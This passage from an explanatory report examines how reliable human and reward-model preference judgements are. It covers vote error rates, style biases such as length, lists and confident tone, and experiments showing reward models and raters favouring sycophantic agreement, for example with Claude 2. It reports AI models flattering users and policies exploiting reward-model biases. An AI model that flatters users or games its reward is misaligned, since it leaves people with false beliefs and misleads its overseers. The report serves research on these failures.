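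With three judges, we can estimate how often each is wrong without assuming that they are equally accurate. Suppose one response in each pair is better and the judges err independently. If judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, then any two judges agree at a rate $A_{ij}$ that satisfies

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three judges give three such equations, and solving them for the visitor's accuracy $p_v$ gives

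$$(2p_v - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{v1} - 1)(2A_{v2} - 1)}{2A_{12} - 1}$$

where 1 and 2 are the experts. The table applies this to the Arena figures and to a similar check in *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of votes on models that can read images. There, three PhD students re-judged 100 contests. The last row treats the students as equally accurate, since only their average agreement is available.

| Contests | Visitor and expert agree | Experts agree | Implied visitor error | Implied expert error |
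|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 22% | 10%, 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 13% | 17%, 5% |
| Image-reading models, ties excluded | 72% | 77% | 20% | 13% |

With so few contests, each agreement rate could be off by five points or more, which probably explains why one expert did worse than the visitors in the second row. Mistakes that visitors and experts share are not counted. Some of the "errors" will also be differences in what people wanted, which the visitor can judge better than the expert. Even so, the estimated error rates for visitors in all three rows are between 13% and 22%, close to those estimated from agreement rates for OpenAI's hired contractors.

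Errors at this rate need not distort a ranking. *VisionArena* ranked the models using expert labels on 516 contests, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those from public votes. A model's score averages many votes, so random errors mostly cancel, but errors that favour a style raise the scores of models that use it more than others do.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) discusses bad votes from visitors who don't care and click at random, visitors who try to push a favourite model up the ranking, and visitors who face two answers that are hard to tell apart. A careless vote often looks the same as a vote on a near-tie, but a careless visitor may be easier to spot, because their votes taken together would rank the models differently from everyone else's.

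In the harshest audit, Surge AI re-judged 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells human annotation, so it benefits if developers stop trusting free public votes. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, or how it counted ties. Ties can change the result a great deal. In *VisionArena*, experts disagreed with visitors on 28% of contests when ties were excluded and 44% when they were included. With ties included, experts also disagreed with each other on 41%. If Surge AI counted ties, its 52% is only somewhat higher than *VisionArena*'s 44%. If it didn't, its reviewers agreed with visitors less often than they would have by chance, which would suggest that the sample was unusual.

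Surge AI's examples are more useful than its total. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the losing answer explained that it isn't. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. Surge AI thinks the false answer won because it looked more confident, but one vote can't show why the visitor chose it. Testing that explanation would take many votes and a way to separate the effect of confidence from that of other differences between the answers.

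### Longer answers and tidier ones

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to measure how far style affects votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gains an extra term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ gives the weight of each difference. For length, the difference is the gap between the two lengths divided by their sum, so it is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words. LMSYS then rescaled each difference to make the weights comparable.

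In LMSYS's calculation, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS rescaled these features to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model. The same advantage in lists would win less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

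Style had small effects on single votes but large effects on the ranking, because many of the top models were close in strength. When LMSYS controlled for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for emoji and emotional tone. Length kept nearly the same weight, a very positive tone helped slightly, and the number of emojis made almost no difference. The emoji result counts against Surge AI's claim that sprinkling in emojis is one of the easiest ways to climb the ranking. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival public ranking from Scale AI, which sells annotation, as Surge AI does. That ranking controls for length, formatting and loading time.

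LMSYS called its analysis observational. A longer answer may win because it contains a worked explanation that the shorter one lacks, in which case the weight on length partly measures quality.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that influence raters' choices without deciding in advance what those features might be. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using about four of its 32 features. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, based on the pairs where it was strongest. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

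In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. These effects look much larger than those LMSYS found. A likely reason is that LMSYS's formula includes the strength of the model that wrote each answer, while Movva and colleagues' does not. If stronger models use more formatting, part of the 19 points comes from better content. Movva and colleagues note that the features they measured may not cause raters' choices, but that a model can learn them regardless.

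Raters' preferences also vary between datasets. Reddit and Arena voters favoured flippant jokes, but Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred responses without them. A developer who mixes these datasets is training on labels that contradict each other. Still, the features predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full reward model scored 0.766. A short list of plain descriptions can therefore capture much of what a reward model learns about these subjective conversations, and many of those descriptions concern manner more than content.

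### Rewriting answers to isolate style

Researchers can test whether style itself sways people by changing the style and leaving the content alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer back into an ordinary one, so that both versions would carry any traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer.

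On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices. For reward models, the average correlation was +0.36. Lists were the exception, and people liked them about as much as reward models did. Reward models and AI judges together preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

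Bharadwaj and colleagues trace this to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, raters had chosen the response with list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one response had it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(54.4/45.6)$, or about 0.18. If two responses are otherwise equal, a reward model that has learned this difference will score the one with jargon higher every time, even though raters chose jargon only slightly more often than not.

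The raters may not have liked the jargon itself. Experts use technical terms, so in ordinary data jargon may be more common in better answers. A reward model can learn this association and reward jargon even in answers where it adds nothing. The policy could then receive more reward for a worse response even if every label were correct, so counting wrong labels would not reveal the problem.

*From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a particular format.

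### Confidence and factual errors

A confident tone can do more damage than formatting because it can stop raters from noticing mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first measured how much errors affect raters' scores. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 responses, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group scored the same responses overall from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and details that contradicted the source text lowered it much less.

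The small penalty could mean that people don't care much about facts, or that they don't notice when the facts are wrong. A second experiment suggests that they miss at least some errors. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers saw the responses but not the instructions. The researchers then annotated 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

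Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, because the cautious responses were shorter and contained fewer claims that could be false. Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), but this doesn't establish whether assertiveness made responses seem better or better responses seemed more assertive.

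The researchers who supplied the reference judgement also designed the experiment, and could presumably tell which responses were meant to sound confident. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so they had to exclude refusals from the main comparison. The crowdworkers also scored responses individually instead of choosing between two. The experiment still shows a systematic error whose cause is identifiable and easy for a policy to produce, but these weaknesses mean it doesn't provide a divergence rate.

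*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly help crowdworkers. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding, since a separate question about accuracy helps only raters who can spot the error.

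Real training data shows signs of the same preference. Movva and colleagues found that among Anthropic's crowdworkers, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, and this feature appeared in 23% of pairs. Many of those labels are probably right, since "I don't really know" is a poor answer to an easy question, but a model could still learn from them never to express doubt. Raters don't reward certainty everywhere, though. In PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting a definite opinion lowered a response's win rate by 8 points, and declining to give any opinion lowered it by 14.

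### When a preference for style is a mistake

Style is part of what people want from a chatbot. In the Manning edition of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys. His example is Llama 3, whose high Arena ranking people commonly attribute to its more entertaining personality, and he concludes that making models more fun is a real benefit. If two answers contain the same facts, a reader who chooses the one with bullet points because it is easier to use isn't making an error.

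A reasonable test is whether the rater would keep the same choice after learning everything relevant about both responses. The person who preferred bullet points would, but the visitor who voted for the wrong answer about cake pans presumably would not if they needed the answer to bake a cake. The result can depend on the task. A vague reply to small talk may be perfectly good, but an answer to a scientific question needs to be specific, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues used scientific questions to study vagueness.

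A known preference for style can still produce a wrong choice when it outweighs a difference in quality. By LMSYS's weights, an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.249 to an answer's score, enough to beat a better answer only if the better answer would otherwise have won less than about 56% of the votes. Pairs that close usually differ little in quality, so choosing the worse response does little harm. A false claim in a confident answer is more serious. The rater never sees the error and so can't weigh it against the pleasant tone, which means the loss in quality can be of any size.

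Pooling raters' preferences can give some people responses in a format they like less, even when no rater has made a mistake. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, although most preferred lists. A reward model trained on all of them together will favour lists for everyone. Movva and colleagues predicted individual choices slightly better after learning this one preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations.

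Whether a vote counts as an error can depend on whose standard is used, as votes on refusals show. The strongest effect Movva and colleagues found in the Arena data was a 31-point penalty for refusing a request, and many of the refused requests were for toxic or illegal material. Votes against those refusals were correct by the visitors' own standard, but they were predictable errors by the standard of a developer who wants a safe model. A reward model trained on the original labels learned to prefer unsafe answers, scoring 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When Movva and colleagues flipped the 1,000 labels where the refusal feature was strongest, the model's accuracy on that test rose to 46.2% and its other abilities did not suffer.

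All of these audits treat a rater's preferences as fairly stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes auditing the rater's condition as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may begin to favour different responses, perhaps those that offer immediate and intense emotional support. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and adding more raters would not average the shift away. This is still a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study but no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with much less from people who compare chatbot responses. Testing the idea directly would require records of what raters had seen and how long they had been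 working, which preference datasets usually lack.

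## Do raters and reward models favour flattery?

A policy that learns to tell people they are right can leave them with false beliefs, whereas a preference for bullet points does little harm. Flattery is also harder to audit than formatting, because agreeing with the user is often correct. A good response agrees with a user who says that the Moon's gravity raises the tides, but corrects one who says that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.

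Choosing the response that agrees with the user can count towards the divergence rate only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Suppose raters see 1,000 pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other disagrees, and the user is right in 800 of them. A rater who never made a mistake would pick the agreeing response 80% of the time, so counting agreement alone would make this rater appear to favour flattery.

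The opposite fault is unwarranted pushback, where a response challenges a user who is right. A model that contradicted everyone would pass a test that measured only agreement with falsehoods, so Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests both whether a model resists users' incorrect suggestions and whether it accepts their correct ones.

### The experiments on Claude 2

The best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy concerns Claude 2, an Anthropic model long since replaced. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first showed that five assistants of the time easily gave way to users. When a user questioned a correct answer, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then looked for a cause in the preference data.

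"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and how well a response matched the user's views. It then fitted a formula that gives each feature its own weight in predicting which response raters chose, similar to the one LMSYS later used for style.

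The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of winming by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness improved a response's chances. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features with the strongest effect, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more.

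Because truthfulness has its own weight, the weight on matching the user's views should show how much agreement adds when two responses are equally true. This partly separates warranted from unwarranted agreement, but it depends on GPT-4 correctly judging which response was truer. The feature also covered the user's preferences, not just their beliefs. Offering vegetarian recipes to someone who asked for them matches a stated preference but is not flattery. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from raters rewarding responses that did what the user asked.

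A second experiment used beliefs that the researchers had checked. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, according to how likely Claude 2 thought each one was to be true. In each test a user stated the misconception and asked for comment. Three kinds of reply were available:

- a bare correction, written by a person
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
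- a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, which a reward model had picked as the best of 4,096 attempts

Claude 2's reward model scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. The bare corrections may have lost mainly because they explained nothing, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence that the model favours flattery than it first appears.

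Five crowdworkers then compared each pair of replies, one correcting the misconception with an explanation and the other agreeing with it persuasively. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up. The beliefs were somebody else's, so flattery can't have influenced the workers much, and their mistakes mostly show how persuasive a false answer can be. A user who holds the belief has a further reason to like that answer, because it agrees with them.

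Two features of the design probably inflate the rate on the hardest misconceptions. First, only the sycophantic replies went through the selection from 4,096 attempts. Second, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. True statements would tend to end up at the hardest levels, which hold the statements Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. For example, the second-hardest level includes the claim that centrifugal force acts outwards on rotating objects, which is correct in a rotating frame of reference.

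The last experiment tested whether the reward model could pick out truthful replies from a model that rarely gave them. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always choosing a truthful reply when there was one would have lowered that to about 25%. A truthful reply was therefore available for about 75% of these misconceptions, and in roughly two-thirds of those cases the reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher.

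When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the same reward model picked truthful replies more often. It must have been able to identify some of them already but scored them lower without the request, so an inability to identify truthful replies doesn't fully explain its earlier choices.

Results were milder for a model that nobody had told to flatter. It repeated users' mistakes and adopted their wrong answers less often when Claude 2's reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses. But Claude 2 itself came to repeat users' mistakes more often during reinforcement learning, so a reward model's effect depends partly on how developers use it.

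### Comfort and advice

Many conversations contain nothing as easy to check as a misconception. If someone asks whether they were wrong to shout at their daughter, a chatbot can flatter them without saying anything false. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy, which they define as protecting the user's self-image too much. They had GPT-4o mark whether each response validated the user's feelings, avoided giving direct guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the situation, treating each as a sign of social sycophancy.

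They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, and in 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. In the advice data, 38% of preferred responses and 33% of rejected ones validated the user, while 58% of preferred responses and 54% of rejected ones were indirect. In Anthropic's data, 5% of preferred responses and 4% of rejected ones validated the user, while 47% and 41% were indirect. Accepting the user's framing was not significantly linked to preference in either set.

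These gaps are small, and it isn't clear that they come from mistakes. Raters showed no preference for responses that accept a doubtful premise, which is the sign that most resembles an error. Validation and tactful hedging can be part of good advice. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test of sycophancy, criticises *ELEPHANT* for counting warmth against a response. Its researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that passed *ELEPHANT* with low scores on all three signs, but most of these replies failed the part of the new test that measures whether a reply suitably acknowledges the user's feelings. Raters who slightly prefer validating responses may simply prefer kind ones.

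Measuring how people react to flattering advice gives better evidence of harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot designed to be either flattering or frank.

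In both experiments, participants who got the flattering version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. After discussing their own conflicts, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got the frank version, and were 10% less willing to make amends.

Nobody in these experiments compared a flattering response with a frank one, so the results don't show how often people would choose flattery. Some might prefer the frank answer if they saw both. The second experiment also used deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. In the first experiment the verdict was clear, but participants only imagined the dispute and had no stake in the answer. Even so, both they and the people discussing their own lives rated the flattering version higher.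 Paid raters usually have no stake in the answer either, but users who rate their own conversations do. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

### Checking whether the user was right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) measures sycophancy by counting only unwarranted agreement.

Their grader is an AI judge. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader flags a response for inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging, and for inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid claim.

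In one of the study's examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to post fake reviews from several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. A response can express any amount of sympathy about the daughter without being flagged, as long as it objects to the fake reviews.

Three members of the team tested the grader by labelling 299 responses themselves. It matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that most of them considered acceptable, so about 15% of its flags were false alarms by their standard. It also matched the agreed verdict of five experts on 93% of 99 further cases. In both tests, people discussed their disagreements before settling the labels, so these figures don't measure how well people working independently would agree with the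 grader or with each other.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets from earlier sections: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. Community Alignment's raters had chosen one response out of four, and splitting those choices into pairs gave 32,891 comparisons.

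| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The margin is the first column minus the third, in percentage points. Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When the two responses differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which is close to chance.

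Gemini 3 Flash did the main grading. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded many of the same pairs, the margins were still positive in all three datasets, at 7 to 10 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 for Community Alignment. But any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on which response, if either, was more agreeable for only 54% to 61% of pairs.

Random grading mistakes shrink the measured margin, so the true preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than the table shows. For example, if the grader ordered 20% of the untied pairs wrongly, a true rate of 65% would appear as 59%.

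### Where the preference for agreement is strongest

Raters who simply liked agreement would favour it whether or not the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this by splitting the pairs according to the validity and subject of the user's claims. A conversation with several claims counts under the least valid one. These are some of the margins, again in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
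|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters strongly preferred agreement when the user was right, but barely preferred it when the user made an invalid moral claim. Careful raters would produce roughly this pattern. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly towards agreement with valid claims and slightly against agreement with invalid moral ones. Their margin for agreement was −7.7 when users made unsupported claims about themselves.

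Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, and its largest margin in the table is on invalid moral claims. If ties were as common for those claims as in Arena overall, voters chose the more agreeable response in about 74% of the untied pairs. Arena's voters are the users who made the claims, which may be why they were so reluctant to choose a response that challenged them.

The figure may partly reflect chance. The study reports any group with more than 100 pairs, and in a group close to that minimum, chance alone could move the margin by about 13 points either way. The more agreeable response also isn't necessarily sycophantic. If two responses both tell the user that a plan is wrong, the gentler one is more agreeable, and a rater can reasonably prefer it.

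The margin also varied with whether the grader judged that the user was open to disagreement or wanted only to hear that they were right. On valid claims, the Arena margin was +21.8 for users who seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 for those who seemed open to it. On invalid claims from users who seemed open, it was −3.5, so these users were slightly more likely to vote for the response that criticised their claim. For the same kind of claim, the margin was +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment.

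The stakes, meaning the potential harm from mistaken agreement, should matter most to a developer who cares about harm. As the stakes went from low to high, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF, rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena, and hardly changed in Community Alignment.

Even Community Alignment's raters did not consistently resist flattery. Among its American raters, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1, although this comes from only 375 pairs, or about 125 original choices. On contested claims that users made about themselves, their margin was −14.2. Even within a single dataset, then, it is hard to say that raters have one general attitude towards flattery.

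### Raters rarely punish unwarranted agreement

The margins above compare how agreeable two responses are. A more direct measure of the divergence rate is how often raters chose the faulty response when only one of the two had a fault. The "faulty response chosen" columns in the table show this for unwarranted agreement and unwarranted pushback, based on counts in the appendix to the Meta study.

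| Dataset | Only the chosen response agreed wrongly | Only the rejected response agreed wrongly | Faulty response chosen | Only the chosen response pushed back wrongly | Only the rejected response pushed back wrongly | Faulty response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 39% |

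Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the net preference for unwarranted agreement is small: 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These figures count against the view that raters strongly prefer flattery, but they are less reassuring about how often raters choose badly. If raters noticed unwarranted agreement and minded it, they would reject the faulty response well over half the time, and they did not do so in any of the three datasets. In 7% to 11% of the response pairs, the rater chose a response that agreed wrongly over one that did not.

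Not all of those choices were mistakes. The response that agreed wrongly may have been better in other ways, and some of the flags were false alarms. The main grader flagged 42% of responses in the comparison between judges, while the other two flagged 31% and 32%. Random false alarms would also pull the share of faulty choices towards 50%, and the figures are close to that. But raters did better with unwarranted pushback, choosing the faulty response only 26% to 41% of the time. Users usually notice when a chatbot wrongly contradicts them, but nothing alerts a user who is wrong and is told they are right.

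The Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate of what a reward model could learn from the Arena pairs. If the responses were otherwise equal, unwarranted agreement would raise a response's score by $\ln(10.9/8.8)$, or about 0.21, and unwarranted pushback would lower it by $\ln(6.3/2.2)$, or about 1.05. A policy that could not tell whether the user was right would then do better to agree. These estimates are rough because they come from different sets of pairs and ignore everything else about the responses. In Community Alignment, unwarranted agreement would barely change the score, but unwarranted pushback would still lower it by about 0.44.

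### What a small average can hide

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. They see a narrower effect that depends on who the raters are, what claims users make and what instructions the raters follow. They recommend that developers check these groups separately and rebalance the data before training on it.

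Flattery could still be a problem in training even if the average looks harmless, partly because a policy can behave differently on different prompts. If invalid moral claims made up 3% of Arena's pairs, their margin of +23.4 would add only 0.7 points to the overall figure. But a policy could learn to flatter people who describe bad behaviour and hardly change on anything else. Someone who came to the chatbot with a bad plan would then be flattered every time.

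A reward model could also learn to favour agreement with mistaken users even if raters usually chose correctly. Suppose that each of 1,000 pairs contains one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The user is right in 800 pairs, and raters choose agreement in 65% of those. The user is wrong in the other 200, and raters choose agreement in 40% of those. Agreement then wins 520 pairs where the user is right and 80 where the user is wrong, or 60% overall. A reward model that could not distinguish the two groups would score agreement higher by $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41, on every prompt, including those where most raters preferred to correct the user.

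Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. They did not test it, because they trained no model on these labels. (Their separate training experiment used rewards from AI judges.)

How widely a reward model favours agreement over truth should depend on how well it can tell true claims from false ones. Developers build reward models from capable language models, which can probably recognise a myth about the Great Wall as false. The risk is greater for claims that are hard to check. The results from Claude 2 fit this, since its reward model did worst on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most believable.

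Preference labels may not be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of their training. It used three measures of sycophancy, for nine comparisons in total. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, when its developers trained it on tasks with checkable answers.

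Yang and colleagues also looked at the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates answers that agree with the user's opinion from answers that disagree, and measured how strongly each piece of training text produced it. Chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three models' preference data. But they found the pattern using questions of opinion in politics, philosophy and AI research, where agreeing with the user need not be a mistake, so the result has the same weakness as a plain count of agreement.

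The study provides less evidence about human raters than its title suggests. Tülu 3's developers used GPT-4o to judge preference pairs, so those labels record an AI's preferences. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizeable share of the example responses used in the earlier fine-tuning came from leading companies' models, which had already gone through preference training. Some of the flattery the models learned from those examples could have come from human raters' preferences.

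If a model already flatters users when preference training begins, the training can correct this only if the labels penalise unwarranted agreement. The labels in the Meta study's three datasets did not. Sharma and colleagues made a similar point about Claude 2, which was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning started. A reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it, but Claude 2 was still sycophantic after training.

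## How the rate changes as tasks grow harder

When crowdworkers compared replies to common misconceptions, they chose the false reply more often as the misconceptions got harder. Developers now train models for medical questions, legal research and software projects, where judging a response is harder still. A rater may not know the subject, may not have time to check the response, or may be unable to see what happens to someone who acts on it. All three can make raters prefer the worse response more often, but they differ in how easily a model could predict the resulting errors.

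### When raters don't know the subject

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind paid 475 people to research 1,918 sentences from its Gemini models' responses and judge whether each was accurate. The study scored their judgements against labels from a more reliable group of raters. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, the majority verdict 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

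The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. Lower confidence is a rough sign of a harder sentence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was wrong 28.7% of the time and the AI 39.5%. The overall figures imply error rates of about 18% for the human majority and 8% for the AI on the other 1,638 sentences. The sentences that confuse an AI aren't always the ones that confuse people, so sorting them by human difficulty would probably show a steeper rise in human errors.

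People can do little better than guessing on specialist questions. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants working from their own knowledge were right 55% of the time, and only 60% of the time on questions where they said they were doing more than guessing.

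Training raters can help, but it is slow. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new annotators typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training to label videos with 90% accuracy.

### How often experts agree

Developers can hire experts to judge responses to harder tasks. But most professional work has no known correct answers to check their judgments against, so studies of experts usually report how often they agree with each other, which is weaker evidence about error than such a check would be.

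In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with a human expert's. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average, and each comparison took more than an hour. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time on far shorter responses, so agreement seems similar across very different kinds of work. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models improve, experts will probably agree less often about their work.

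Physicians disagree about medical answers too. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice from chatbots, physicians judge whether a response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people who gave that answer at random with the same frequency would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36, compared with 0.45 for InstructGPT's contractors. HealthBench's developers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

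Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out information, compared with 13.2% where it involved no uncertainty. Ambiguous medical evidence made little difference, with disagreement at 13.4%. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit when the medical evidence is uncertain, but fill in a patient's missing details differently. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

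Medical diagnosis shows more clearly how experts do on hard cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite studies in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the accepted diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline abnormality. In a related study, pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A model could hardly predict an error that the expert might not repeat, so many of these errors must be random.

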